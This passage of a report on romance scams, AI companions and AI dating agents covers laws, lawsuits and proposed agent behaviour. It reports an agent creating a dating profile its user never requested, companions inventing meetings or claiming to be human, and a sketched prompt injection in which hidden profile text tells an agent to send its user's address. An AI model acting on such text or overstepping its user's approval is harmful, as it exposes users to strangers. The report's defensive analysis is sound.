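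The two sides often argue about different tools. Scam Alert gives its result only to the user, and no message leaves the phone unless the user chooses to send it. Meta publishes the model so that outsiders can check what it detects. Meta also records each version in a public log before any phone can download it, which would expose an attempt to give one person a special model. The usage counts Meta receives combine many people's figures and contain random noise, so they reveal almost nothing about any one user.

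These precautions largely address the worry about secret targeting, as long as independent researchers do the checking. A future law could still require the same software to report what it finds.

A tool that informs only its user also protects only people who want the information. Priya would like to know that Tom resembles a scammer, but a man who sends abuse images won't install a detector that could expose him. Stopping him would require something he can't switch off. In June 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation (2026) and others called for nudity blocking on children's devices and asked the government to consider mandatory detection and blocking of child abuse images on all devices. The second proposal would put a compulsory scanner on the phones of people nobody suspects, so the privacy objection applies much more strongly to it than to Scam Alert.

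Independent testing could settle some of the factual disputes. The British government paid for five prototype tools to protect children in encrypted services and had outside academics assess them. REPHRAIN's *Evaluation Report* describes the assessment as apparently the first independent public evaluation of its kind. The scam alerts already on people's phones would also benefit from independent testing.

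Platforms can monitor metadata instead of reading messages. The NSPCC suggests looking for adults who repeatedly contact large numbers of children or who create fake profiles. This works in encrypted services, but it could flag a swimming coach who messages the whole team and miss an adult who has moved a single child to WhatsApp, since an uncle's metadata could look the same.

### What police figures count

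People on both sides of this dispute cite police records. NSPCC's *Data shows how criminals are using private messaging platforms* reports that UK police recorded 7,263 offences of sexual communication with a child in a year. Among police forces with comparable data, the number had almost doubled since the offence took effect in 2017/18. Police identified the platform in 2,111 cases, of which 40% took place on Snapchat, 9% on WhatsApp and 9% on Facebook and Instagram.

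The platform is unknown for the other 71% of offences. Snapchat accounted for about 844 of the identified cases. Its share of all offences could be anywhere from about 12%, if none of the unidentified offences happened there, to about 83%, if all of them did.

Even complete records wouldn't measure how risky each platform is. A service that most teenagers use every day will have more offences than one that few use, so a fair comparison needs the number of children on each service and how much time they spend there. A company that looks hard for grooming and reports it will also add to the police figures, while an encrypted service may add little because nobody found the messages. When a groomer meets a child in a game and moves the conversation to Snapchat, the record may name only Snapchat, even though a tool in the game might have prevented the offence.

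The rise since 2017/18 may likewise reflect more crime, more reporting or both. It also can't show whether Britain's newer rules have helped, because the data in the NSPCC's research predates measures under the Online Safety Act, according to a minister's answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2025).

### Prompts on dating apps

For years, Tinder has shown an "Are You Sure?" prompt to users who are about to send a message that looks offensive, and a "Does This Bother You?" prompt that asks recipients of such messages whether they want to report them. Match Group told Ofcom that Tinder showed "Are You Sure?" 250 million times in the first half of 2024, and that users changed their behaviour 17% of the time.

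That would be over 42 million changed messages in six months, but Match Group doesn't explain what counted as a change. Some senders may have apologised or deleted the message, while others may have swapped an insult for one the filter didn't detect. The company acknowledges that keyword detection misses some harmful behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Tinder's Answer to Dating App Burnout* reports that Tinder began moving both prompts to large language models in 2026, so the older figures may not describe the current version.

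Axios' *Tinder tries to curb offensive messages* (2021) reports that Tinder's prompt to senders reduced offensive language by 10% in early testing, and that people who saw it were less likely to be reported for inappropriate messages over the next month. Recipients whom Tinder asked about a message were 46% more likely to report it. The article doesn't mention random assignment, so part of the difference may come from who saw the prompts.

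These figures don't cover requests to leave the app. A prompt to reread a message may help a man who doesn't realise he sounds rude, but a scammer who asks for a phone number does so deliberately. Prompting the recipient is the better model for off-platform moves, since Priya can still refuse or report Tom when she sees the prompt.

Identity checks happen before anyone has become attached. Tinder's Face Check scans members' faces to check whether they are real people and match their photographs. Together with other measures, it cut members' exposure to potential bad actors by more than 60% and reports about them by more than 40%, according to company figures in the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *How Match Group is Strengthening Safety Measures to Protect Users From Scams*. The figures don't separate Face Check's effect from that of the other measures, and scammers who use their own photographs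 could still pass.

Match Group's *How We Keep You Safe* adds that the company removes 80% of harmful accounts before any user reports them. That can only mean 80% of the accounts it eventually identified, so the figure leaves out a scammer who moves his matches to WhatsApp on the first day and whom nobody reports to the dating app.

### Trials of warnings

Better evidence that warnings work comes from research on older scams. *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* (Scheibe et al., 2014) describes a field experiment with people who had already fallen for telemarketing fraud. The researchers warned participants about a particular scam. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant with telemarketing experience called them with a fake offer, using either the same scam or a different one.

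Both kinds of warning made people less likely to accept the offer outright. People who had heard about that exact scam were more likely to refuse flatly, but this effect faded over time, while the more general benefit lasted.

In romance-baiting, the request for money usually comes weeks after the switch to another channel, and a specific warning given at the switch may have lost much of its force by then. A second warning when Tom first mentions investing would reach Priya closer to when she might lose money, but it would have to come from her agent or her phone.

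Fraud education on its own can achieve very little. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten rounds of fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation over eight months. They randomly assigned employees to different kinds of training or to none, and the training appeared when someone fell for a fake email. Failure rates in the trained and untrained groups differed by less than two percentage points on average, and many people closed the training page almost at once. The result may not carry over to dating, because employees busy with email have less at stake than someone deciding whether to trust a new partner. But it suggests that a company shouldn't assume a warning works just because it has shown it to millions of people.

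No published trial appears to have tested a warning about leaving a platform, with adults or children. A dating app could run one by randomly showing half its members a specific warning when a match asks for their number. The other half would get the app's usual treatment, so nobody would lose any protection. The company would have to ask both groups about losses a few months later, because most losses would happen on other services.

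If 1% of people who moved off-platform without a warning later lost money, and a warning prevented a tenth of those losses, a trial would need about 150,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Most university researchers couldn't recruit that many people, but a large platform probably could, since Tinder showed its "Are You Sure?" prompt more than a million times a day.

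## When an AI introduces two people or acts for one of them

Priya's agent sent her number to Tom, though neither of them had agreed to it. The agent's duties to each of them depend on its job. An AI can advise one person about a stranger, write and negotiate for one person, or match two people and work for both.

### Advising one person

People who use AI for dating most often ask a chatbot to draft messages or interpret the ones they receive, according to ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026). If Priya pastes in Tom's messages and asks what he wants, the chatbot is her adviser. It should give her an honest opinion and tell her how little a few messages can show.

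It has only her account, and it may lean towards what she already thinks. ABC News' *AI chatbots are helping people talk with dating partners* (2026) points out that many chatbots aim to please. Liesel Sharabi, who runs a relationships lab at Arizona State University, says that describing both sides reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. She suggests treating the answer like one friend's opinion.

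Because of this bias, an adviser may tell an infatuated user like James that his scammer sounds sincere, or tell a nervous user that an honest man is a fraudster. An adviser does better to ask for facts first, such as whether Tom has mentioned money. The therapist bot failed as an adviser when it praised a child's plan to visit an adult man.

The adviser also has a duty to Tom not to present guesses about him as facts, and to be careful with his messages. Rizz, an app launched in 2022, analyses screenshots of chats from services such as Tinder and iMessage and suggests replies (ABC News' *Got Rizz?*). End-to-end encryption doesn't stop Priya from sharing Tom's messages this way, because she can screenshot the chat on her own phone. Tom may never know that another company has them.

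### Writing for one person

An AI that writes Priya's messages to Tom should be honest with him. It shouldn't invent a hobby for her, or a rival date to hurry him. It should also respect Priya's limits, such as which evenings she is free and how much she wants to reveal. It can't know whether Tom is who he claims to be, or whether an AI is writing for him too.

Logan Ury, Hinge's director of relationship science, told ABC News that AI should be a wingman, not a ghostwriter, because the match should meet the same person they have been talking to. Hinge's tools suggest conversation starters and give feedback on profiles. Facebook Dating has an assistant that helps members search, according to Fortune (2025). In May 2026, Bumble's chief executive promised an assistant called Bee for later that year (Axios, *AI wants to be your wingman*, 2026).

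A general agent can go much further. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, can manage calendars, read and write emails, and send messages through tools like WhatsApp (Fortune, 2026). The Star's *Hot bots* (2026) reports that Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and other platforms. The agent also made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners for their users, and started screening potential dates.

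Luo was looking for love but hadn't asked the agent to help, and he said the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am". He had no matches when the article appeared, so the profile doesn't seem to have led to contact with anyone. His instruction literally covered MoltMatch, which is a platform, so an agent should ask again before presenting its user to strangers, however broad the original instruction was.

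Another popular profile on the site used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia who had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) attributes a fake profile of this kind to OpenClaw, but the entry relies on press coverage. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told Agence France-Presse that a human had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with her pictures. A confirmation message to the agent's user would have protected Luo but not Chong, because in her case the user was probably the impostor.

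Strangers can also manipulate an agent. The security researcher Simon Willison, quoted in Fortune (2026), warns of a "lethal trifecta" in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send messages out. A dating agent with access to Priya's email would have all three. Tom's profile could contain hidden text telling any AI that reads it to send him the home address of its user, and Priya's agent might follow the instruction.

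### Matching two people

An AI matchmaker has two clients, so it owes Priya and Tom equal care and must not tell either one what the other confides. It can't know which of their answers are true or how either behaves in person.

Marie Lansley, a 36-year-old San Franciscan, spent about 15 minutes telling the AI voice on an app called Known about her upbringing, her past relationships and what she was looking for. Weeks later, she got a match and a written summary of why the two might be compatible, according to South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026). The match wasn't her type, and she wasn't keen to pay $15 to meet him. A New York competitor, Amata, arranges about 2,000 first dates a month, its spokesperson told Axios.

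Amata and Known handle introductions differently, judging by Amata's app listing, a review in Dazed and the news report *Known uses voice AI to help you go on more in-person dates*.

| | Amata | Known |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Both users tell their AI matchmaker yes | 24 hours to accept the introduction, then 24 hours to agree to a date |
| Fee | $20 | $15 |
| Talking beforehand | Chat opens two hours before the date | No chat in the app |
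| Meeting place | The AI books a table | The AI helps pick a restaurant |
| Afterwards | Users tell the AI how it went | Users tell the AI how it went |

Both services move people off-platform almost immediately. This makes them a poor fit for romance-baiting, since a worker in a scam compound in Myanmar can't meet someone for dinner in New York. But Priya wouldn't have weeks of messages to help her notice that something was wrong with Tom, so she would learn about him mostly at dinner.

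The fee also reverses the usual commercial incentive. Amata and Known earn money when people agree to meet, so their AIs could benefit the companies by overselling a doubtful match.

### A safe introduction, step by step

The AI first asks each person separately and reveals neither answer until both have said yes. If it told Priya that Tom was already keen, she might feel pressured to agree, and he would know if she refused. The AI treats silence as a no. Known's deadlines help hide a refusal, because it can look the same as a missed deadline. Facebook Dating, by contrast, has a feature that automatically matches members with a surprise person.

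Agreeing to an introduction doesn't mean agreeing to a date or to sharing a phone number, so each needs separate consent. DatingNews reports Known's claim that users accept 50% of its proposed dates, against an average of 1 in 30. Known proposes a date only after both people have shown interest, so the comparison favors Known. The figure also doesn't measure safety.

The AI then checks identity. Match Group's figures for Tinder's Face Check are the best available evidence for this step, though they don't isolate the check's effect. A check like this might have stopped whoever used Chong's pictures. *Spotting Scammers with "Verified" Dating App Profiles* (2026), on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls Face Check a partial improvement with significant flaws.

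Human matchmakers can do more. According to Maclynn's *Dating Safety Guide*, everyone the firm introduces has met one of its matchmakers, and the firm has confirmed their full name and birth date. Even these checks can't show how someone will behave on a date. Criminal record checks could reveal some dangerous people, but the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel states in its terms that it doesn't run them on its users. Because "verified" can mean many things, the AI should tell Priya exactly what it has checked about Tom.

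The AI should share only the details each person has approved. Priya might let Tom see her first name, a photo and her free evenings, but not her surname or workplace. Telling the model to keep the rest private isn't enough, because a hidden instruction in Tom's profile could override it. It is safer to give the part of the system that talks to Tom only the approved details, so that it can't leak the rest. This advice is based on how such attacks work, and nobody appears to have tested it on daters.

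The AI should also disclose which messages it wrote, even though this can make the user look worse. Scott Claessens of the University of Bristol told ABC News' *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026) that his research found others see people who use AI as lazier, less competent and less trustworthy, even when they are honest about it. One student told reporters she wouldn't reply to a potential partner who sent her AI-written messages, while another dater would rather receive an AI-written goodbye than silence.

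These reactions are a reason to disclose, because Tom may care a great deal about who wrote to him, but they don't show that disclosure prevents harm. The better safety argument comes from Gressel and colleagues' trial, in which people came to trust an AI they took for a human. In its *Terms of Service* (2025), MatchWell promises disclosure for "digital twins", AIs that hold the first conversations for members. Tom needs to be told if an AI invents Priya's side of the conversation, but hardly needs to be told if it only corrects her spelling.

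The AI should choose a public meeting place that both people can reach and leave on their own. Amata promises "a safe, central location". Utah State University Extension explains that public places provide witnesses and make it easier to leave. This advice is sensible but untested. O'Brien, Roslan and colleagues (2025) found that many of dating platforms' safety resources shift the burden onto users. An AI that books the table takes back some of that burden. It could also offer to send the plan to a friend, which the City of Phoenix's *Dating Game Plan* advises daters to do themselves.

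Finally, either person can withdraw, and the other learns only that the date is off. If Priya tells the AI that something about Tom frightened her, telling him could put her in danger. The AI should word every cancellation the same way, so that Tom can't work out the reason from the message.

Amata stops suggesting matches for seven days to anyone who cancels two dates in a row, its founder told DatingNews. This deters people who waste others' time, but it also penalises someone who cancelled twice because she felt unsafe, perhaps after the chat with her match opened two hours before dinner. She should be able to avoid the penalty by giving a safety reason privately. The founder says Amata also uses its conversations with users after dates to identify bad behaviour and suspend accounts. This lets the company protect the next person without revealing who complained, although the person reported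 may guess if they had only one date that month. The founder gave no figures on whether any of this reduces harm.

### Three lawsuits over introductions

If Tom assaults Priya, he is responsible. In the United States, whether she can also sue the company that introduced them depends largely on Section 230, a federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. The law doesn't protect the service for content it creates or develops, even in part.

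Matthew Herrick's ex-boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and directed other users to his home and workplace. Morrison & Foerster's *Appeals Court Again Upholds Section 230 Protections in Case Against Grindr* reports Herrick's claim that over 1,000 strangers turned up, and Courthouse News reports his claim that Grindr ignored 50 requests to remove the profiles. In *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of his lawsuit. It reasoned that the harm came from what the ex-boyfriend had posted, and that Grindr's matching and location features were "neutral assistance", equally available to good and bad users. The order doesn't bind later courts.

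A.M. was 11 when Omegle, a website that paired strangers at random for one-on-one chats, connected her with a man in his late thirties. He forced her to send him sexual images over the next three years. In *A.M. v. Omegle.com, LLC*, Mosman (2022), a federal judge in Oregon, let her claims about defective design and missing warnings go ahead. He reasoned that Omegle could have avoided matching children with adults without reviewing anything its users wrote, and that the pairing happened before they exchanged any content. In a second opinion, he compared the site to a hotel that puts random guests in shared rooms without checking their ages. Neither opinion found Omegle liable, because both dealt only with whether the case could continue.

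The law professor Eric Goldman argues in *Omegle Denied Section 230 Dismissal* that the first ruling was wrong. He reasons that if Omegle had matched the two but never let them communicate, the match would have harmed nobody, so the claim must depend on what the man sent. He adds that keeping children and adults apart requires age checks, which cost money and create privacy risks.

A higher court later took a view much closer to Goldman's. John Doe was 15 when he joined Grindr and said he was over 18. In four days the app matched him with four men, and he alleges that each raped him. Three later received criminal sentences. In February 2025, the Ninth Circuit held in *Doe v. Grindr Inc* that preventing such matches would require Grindr to monitor what users post and send, and that its matching features were "content neutral". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October (*Doe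 v. Grindr Inc* docket, 2025).

The Ninth Circuit covers Oregon, so its decision weakens Mosman's reasoning there. A court could still distinguish the cases by their facts. Doe had given Grindr a false age, whereas A.M. alleged that Omegle admitted children from the age of 13 and paired them with adults.

### An AI that picks the match and writes the invitation

The disputed messages came from the AI in the lawsuit over meetings that Gemini allegedly invented, and from other users in the Grindr and Omegle cases. An AI matchmaker falls somewhere between these because it chooses the two people and may write a summary and invitation, but Tom supplies the facts about himself and decides how to behave.

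One argument that such a service is more exposed to liability is that it writes some of the content itself. If the summary calls Tom trustworthy and no user provided that word, the company's own software produced the claim. Goldman's thought experiment also works less well here, because Known can bring two people together before they have exchanged any messages in its app. Harm at dinner therefore needn't depend on anything Tom wrote to Priya.

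They can also argue that choosing a match is the company's own act. Doe's *Reply Brief* (2025) to the Supreme Court argued that Grindr's matching algorithms deserved no immunity, whether they counted as the company's conduct or its content. Another appeals court had accepted a related argument about TikTok's video recommendations in *Anderson v. TikTok*. But Goldman (2025) points out in *A Roundup of Recent Section 230 Decisions Involving Sex Abuse or CSAM* that the court acknowledged its ruling conflicted with seven other federal circuits.

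A company's promises could create further liability. The Ninth Circuit found Grindr's description of a "safe and secure environment" too general to enforce. It contrasted this with specific promises in earlier cases, such as one to unmask users who sent harassing messages. Goldman (2025), in *Ninth Circuit Says Section 230 Preempts “Defective Design” Claims*, doubts that these decisions are consistent. But a company that tells Priya it has checked Tom's passport makes a much more specific claim than Grindr did.

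The opposing argument is that the AI, like Grindr's software, sorts people by their answers and passes some of those answers on, only with more information about each user. Under the reasoning in *Herrick*, a service can be liable for content only if it helped develop what made that content unlawful, and a truthful invitation to dinner is not unlawful. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Grindr in court, argues that victims can hold the perpetrators accountable, and that dating apps without immunity would have more reason to censor their users.

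Even without immunity, the company could still win, because Priya would have to prove that it did something wrong and that this caused her injury. Herrick's claim that Grindr had failed to warn him also fell short on causation, because he had closed his account more than a year before the harassment began.

Under these rulings, an AI matchmaker probably faces more legal risk than a passive service for what it writes and promises, but it isn't clear that it does for its choice of match. Telling Priya that Tom had passed an ID check he never took would be much riskier for the company than wrongly predicting that they would get on.

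When an agent works for one person, it can be hard to tell whether it misbehaved because of poor design or because its user told it to, a question David Krueger of the University of Montreal raised in The Star. A record of what the user approved, and when, would help a court decide. Luo gave a broad instruction, the agent published a profile without checking with him, and the dating site accepted it. Either the agent or the site could have prevented the mistake by asking Luo in one message whether he wanted a profile.

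## What an AI should say and do in each case

### What the laws require

The law already requires a company that offers a companion like June to tell many of its users that she is an AI, but it gives the company much less guidance on what June may propose to them.

New York's companion law has required regular notices since November 2025. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) doesn't require the notice at the start of a conversation more than once a day, so a user who opens the app five times in a day may see it only the first time. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) sets a similar test but applies only to trade and commerce. It might cover Leo selling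 Marta a subscription, but probably not their evening conversations. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

Four stricter laws begin in 2027. Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and New York's *S. 9051--B* (2026) take effect on January 1. The main duties in California's new law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), begin on July 1.

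| Law | Claims to be human | False offers to meet | Secrecy from parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 2025 | Requires a notice | No rule | No rule |
| Maine, 2025 | Requires a notice if the chatbot might mislead a consumer | No rule | No rule |
| California, 2025 | Requires a notice if the chatbot might mislead a user | No rule | No rule |
| EU disclosure duty | Requires a notice unless the AI is obvious | No rule | No rule |
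| Washington, 2027 | Bars them with everyone | May bar some | Bars encouraging minors to withhold information |
| Oregon, 2027 | Bars them with minors | Probably bars them with minors | No rule |
| New York, 2027 | Bars them with minors | May bar some with minors | Bars encouraging minors to keep chats with the AI secret |
| California, 2027 | Bars them with minors | Only through a risk assessment | Bars encouraging minors to hide their use |

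None of these laws mentions meetings, so the column on false offers relies on broader wording. None restricts channel switches either.

Oregon's law comes closest to covering a false offer to meet. It requires operators to prevent material misrepresentations to minors about a companion's "identity, capabilities or training data". The Gwen Stacy bot's promise to text Amir her address would probably qualify. Washington's law protects adults too, because operators must prevent any output that conflicts with the notice that the chatbot isn't human. June's dinner invitation arguably conflicts with that notice, but the promise of a human soulmate to Micky Small and the alleged promise of a robot body to Jonathan Gavalas don't.

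Washington, New York and California have different rules on secrecy, and the differences matter for grooming. A bot that helps a child hide a gaming friend from her mother is encouraging her to withhold information, which Washington bars. New York's wording covers secrecy about chats with the AI. California's covers hiding use of the chatbot, and it separately bars discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to an appropriate adult.

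California may also have a six-month gap in its rules for known minors. The new law deletes the 2025 rules, including the reminder every three hours, without saying when the deletion takes effect. California laws normally take effect on January 1, so the old rules would end then, but their replacements don't start until July.

More states are passing such laws. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve with companion laws by mid-year. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Tennessee prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals, which is relevant to the "therapist" characters that promised confidentiality. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* notes that many operators will have to comply with the California, Oregon and Washington laws at once. Those operators would find it simpler to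 build one companion that never claims to be human or able to meet anyone than to build a more deceptive one for adults in Oregon.

In April 2026, five Chinese agencies issued national Interim Measures on human-like AI (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and the measures took effect on July 15. The December 2025 draft applied mainly to services for the public in mainland China and excluded products for users overseas, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The draft required providers to tell users they were talking to an AI and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use.

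### What developers have published

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version tells Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even while playing a character. It also tells Claude to treat instructions in a stranger's message as information, not orders, and to be honest with people it isn't acting for. These rules would apply if Claude handled Priya's messages to Tom.

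OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In December 2025 the company added rules that its models should avoid immersive romantic role-play with teenagers and shouldn't help them hide unsafe behaviour from their caregivers. Under the Model Spec, agents should also work within limits the user has agreed to. Both documents cover false offers to meet under their general rules about honesty.

A published rule doesn't guarantee the behaviour, as Claude Opus 4.6's uneven admissions in REALITYTEST showed.

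Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors in the United States and told the ABA Journal that it was doing the same in other countries. Meta's 2025 internal standards did not restrict its chatbots from claiming to be human or inviting users to meet.

The replies below go further than any of these laws or documents. They are proposals, and nobody has tested their exact wording on users.

### When a user wants to meet an AI

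Suppose Marta asks Leo to meet her for coffee on Saturday. He could answer, "I'm an AI, so I can't come, and nobody will be there in my place. You could message me from the café, though." This contradicts any belief that Leo is a man or that he could send someone. The conversation then carries on as usual. Besides the ordinary chat, the operator records only an anonymous count of such requests, which would help show how common they are.

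If Marta has asked Leo to stay in character and she is plainly playing, he can leave out the reminder and write that they already have the table by the window. If he can't tell whether she is playing, he should give the reminder.

Harold is deeply involved in a romance with June, an AI companion, when he asks which train will get him to the restaurant by seven. June should stop the role-play and say, "I'm an AI and I made up the dinner. Nobody will be at that address, so please don't travel." June shouldn't add an excuse or suggest another evening, because ChatGPT's apology to Small lost its effect once ChatGPT arranged a second meeting.

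The app then saves a short note that Harold may have believed the invitation. June's model reads the note before every later conversation and can't delete it, so she won't offer him a new address. Harold can see the note too. If he writes that he is leaving anyway, June repeats the warning and the app alerts a human reviewer, who can contact a relative if Harold has named one for this purpose.

Most defenders of role-play accept that the AI should interrupt the story when someone asks about trains. Some would object to the note, since it keeps real restaurants out of a story that Harold may have known all along was fiction. Having the note expire after a few months without further travel plans would partly meet that objection.

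### A child whose gaming friend wants another app

A 12-year-old tells an AI that a friend from a game wants to talk on Discord. The AI could reply, "He might just want to chat, but I can't help you swap usernames with someone you only know online. Has he asked you to keep it secret or send photos? You can keep playing here and show his message to an adult you trust."

The AI doesn't accuse the friend, who is probably harmless, and it doesn't pass on a username. If the child says the friend wants it kept secret, the AI helps her save the messages and report him, and alerts a reviewer. It doesn't automatically tell her parents, because that would be dangerous for some children. California's 2027 law makes a similar exception in cases of self-harm, when the operator needn't notify a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child.

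The operator should keep a one-line note that a friend asked her to move, so that a request for secrecy a week later has some context. New York's 2027 law could conflict with this, because it bars companions from using personal matters that a minor mentioned in an earlier session, with no exception for safety. California also turns off memory for children by default, but its definition of memory leaves out information "necessary to ensure the child's safety". New York's attorney general can make rules under the New York law and could use them to clarify whether it allows such notes.

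People who favour the freedom to leave a platform mostly accept the refusal for a 12-year-old. They would object to the same reply for a 17-year-old, who should normally get a warning and decide for herself.

### Phone numbers and strangers

Priya has been writing to Tom on a dating site for a week and asks her agent to give him her number. The agent could answer, "I've drafted a message with your number. After you leave the site, it can't see what he writes, and he could delete his profile, so I can save a copy first. Shall I send the message?" If she says yes, the agent sends only the number and records what she approved, who received it and when.

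If Tom has already asked for money or secrecy, the agent should mention that first and suggest that she call a friend before deciding. People who want to keep contact on the platform would object that she hasn't yet confirmed who he is, while people who defend her freedom would object if the agent repeated the warning.

Now suppose Tom himself writes, "Text me on WhatsApp, it's easier." Priya's agent is reading her messages, so it answers, "I'm an AI that handles Priya's messages here. I can't share her number or move this chat unless she agrees, but I'll pass on your request." It then tells Priya that Tom asked to move to WhatsApp after two messages, and offers to keep the chat on the site. If she doesn't reply, it takes no further action.

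The agent records the time of Tom's request and Priya's answer. Its first sentence, which discloses that an AI is writing, will annoy some users because people think less of those who let an AI write for them. Without that sentence, Tom would think he was getting to know Priya. The companion laws offer him little help because they protect the person who uses a companion, and he is writing to someone else's agent. The EU's disclosure duty is broader and probably covers him.

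The agent could refuse Tom outright, as a supporter of staying on the platform might want. That would protect Priya if he is a scammer, but an agent that always refused would also turn away honest men she might have said yes to.

### A phone line and a new provider

Leo's company has opened a phone line, and Marta complains that typing on the train makes her ill. Leo can mention the line once: "You can also talk to me by phone. It's the same AI from the same company, calls are free, and you can turn it on in settings." He doesn't call her until she has turned it on. The operator records her choice and the hours when she allows calls. If she says no, the operator stores her refusal as a fixed setting, as Feng and colleagues recommend for unprompted messages.

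People who think an AI should never invite a user to switch channels would prefer a notice in the app, because they would see an offer in Leo's voice as an advertisement. Their objection is much stronger if calls cost money, in which case the message should include the price. A child shouldn't get the offer at all. From January, Washington will bar operators from prompting minors to return to a companion for emotional support. California's law turns off push notifications for children by default but doesn't mention texts or calls, so a company could comply with that default and still text a child.

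If Marta wants to take Leo to another provider, he could reply, "You can download our chats in settings, and I can write a summary of my character for the new app. It's safest to wait for the file before you delete your account. I'll probably sound different there." Leo then writes the summary, leaving out private details about other people unless Marta asks for them. He doesn't plead with her to stay or ask why she's leaving. The operator records when it delivered the file, so Marta can complain if it never arrives.

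Few people would object to helping an adult this way. The user who wrote Leo's description might object if the summary copied text they had chosen to hide. For a child, the protections at the new provider matter more than the convenience of the move, so the AI should involve a parent before it helps. Deleting the old account may also have to wait, because under the California text in GovBuddy, an operator must keep records of chats that indicate a child's serious self-harm for at least three years and can't delete the account during that time.

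### Which channels an agent may open

The replies to Priya and Tom depend on permissions that someone has to set beforehand. A reasonable default for adults would be this:

| What the agent wants to do | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Reply to someone in the channel where they wrote | A general instruction to handle those messages |
| Message its own user in a new channel | The user has turned that channel on |
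| Give someone a phone number, email or home address | The user's approval for that person and that detail |
| Open an account or profile for the user | The user's approval for that service |
| Continue a stranger's chat in another channel | The user's approval, with the reason for asking |
| Arrange a meeting in person | Separate approval from both people |

A model shouldn't enforce the table by itself, because hidden instructions could manipulate it. Ordinary software can hold Priya's number and release it only after she taps a button that the model can't press. This interrupts her more often. An agent that asks about every message will teach her to approve without reading, so the table allows ordinary replies without approval and requires it only when someone would gain a new way to reach her.

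After a move, some information should follow the user automatically. The phone line should have Marta's age group, the limits she has set, any safety note and the same procedure for a suicidal caller as the app. The first call should open with a statement that she is talking to an AI. The line should start without Leo's memories of their chats and offer to add them, because Marta may ring him on speaker with her sister in the room and may not want him to bring up last night's conversation.

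Information can also move from the rest of her phone into the chat. EPIC's model law, by Winters and colleagues, would restrict companies from using personal data from outside the chatbot to shape its replies. Under it, Leo couldn't use her location to suggest that she ring him from the station.

### Human reviewers and logs

A human reviewer should hear about only three situations: a threat to someone's life, an adult who seems to be grooming a child, and a user who sets off to meet an AI after it has told him not to. Two adults exchanging phone numbers doesn't need review, even if they do it early. The reviewer should see only the messages needed to judge the danger, and the app should tell the user that a person will read them, unless telling the user would put a child at risk.

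When a child is at risk of suicide, California law requires chatbot operators to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. An operator could therefore comply without telling anyone in the family at the time. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents, which makes the rule sound stricter than it is.

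The law leaves most other decisions about logs to the operator. An earlier version of the California bill defined an "ephemeral mode" that would delete chats within 48 hours (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026), but the final law has no such mode. Deleting chats that quickly would protect users from a buyer like the one that won Character.AI's auction, since a company can't sell chats it no longer has. But it would also delete messages that a victim of romance-baiting, which takes weeks, may need a year later.

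Keeping the records in different places solves much of this. Priya's copy of Tom's profile and messages can stay on her own phone until she deletes it. The operator needs only the permission record, which it could keep for as long as Tom has her number, plus a year in case of a dispute. It could delete safety notes after six months without a further incident, and let users choose how long it keeps ordinary chats. These periods are judgements, since no study compares them. The longer the operator keeps records, the more the police can ask for. Winters and colleagues would require a proper warrant before a company hands over chats.

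### Tests before release

From July 2027, California will require operators that admit children to assess the risks of a new or substantially changed companion before they release it. The assessment has to cover foreseeable physical harm, which could include a child travelling to an invented address. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must explain why. No well-known benchmark covers off-platform moves, so developers would have to write their own tests, perhaps like these:

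| Failure | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Offering to meet | Simulated users flirt, hint at meeting and ask for an address | Share of chats in which the AI offers or accepts a real meeting |
| Leaving a false belief in place | A user in a story asks about trains or parking | Share of chats in which the AI fails to say nobody will be there, or later takes it back |
| Denying that it is an AI | Users ask in many wordings, including "are you real?" | Admission rate for the worst wording |
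| Sharing details without approval | Strangers ask for a number, openly or through hidden text | Share of attempts that obtain anything |
| Helping a child move or keep a secret | A simulated child describes an online friend | Share of replies that help |
| Pressuring a user who leaves | A user asks to export chats or stop | Share of replies with guilt, pleading or delay |
| Losing a limit after a move | A user refuses calls in the app, then texts the new line | Share of refusals that the new channel ignores |
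| Needless refusal | Adults swap numbers, write love stories or plan dates with people | Share of requests that the AI refuses or warns about twice |

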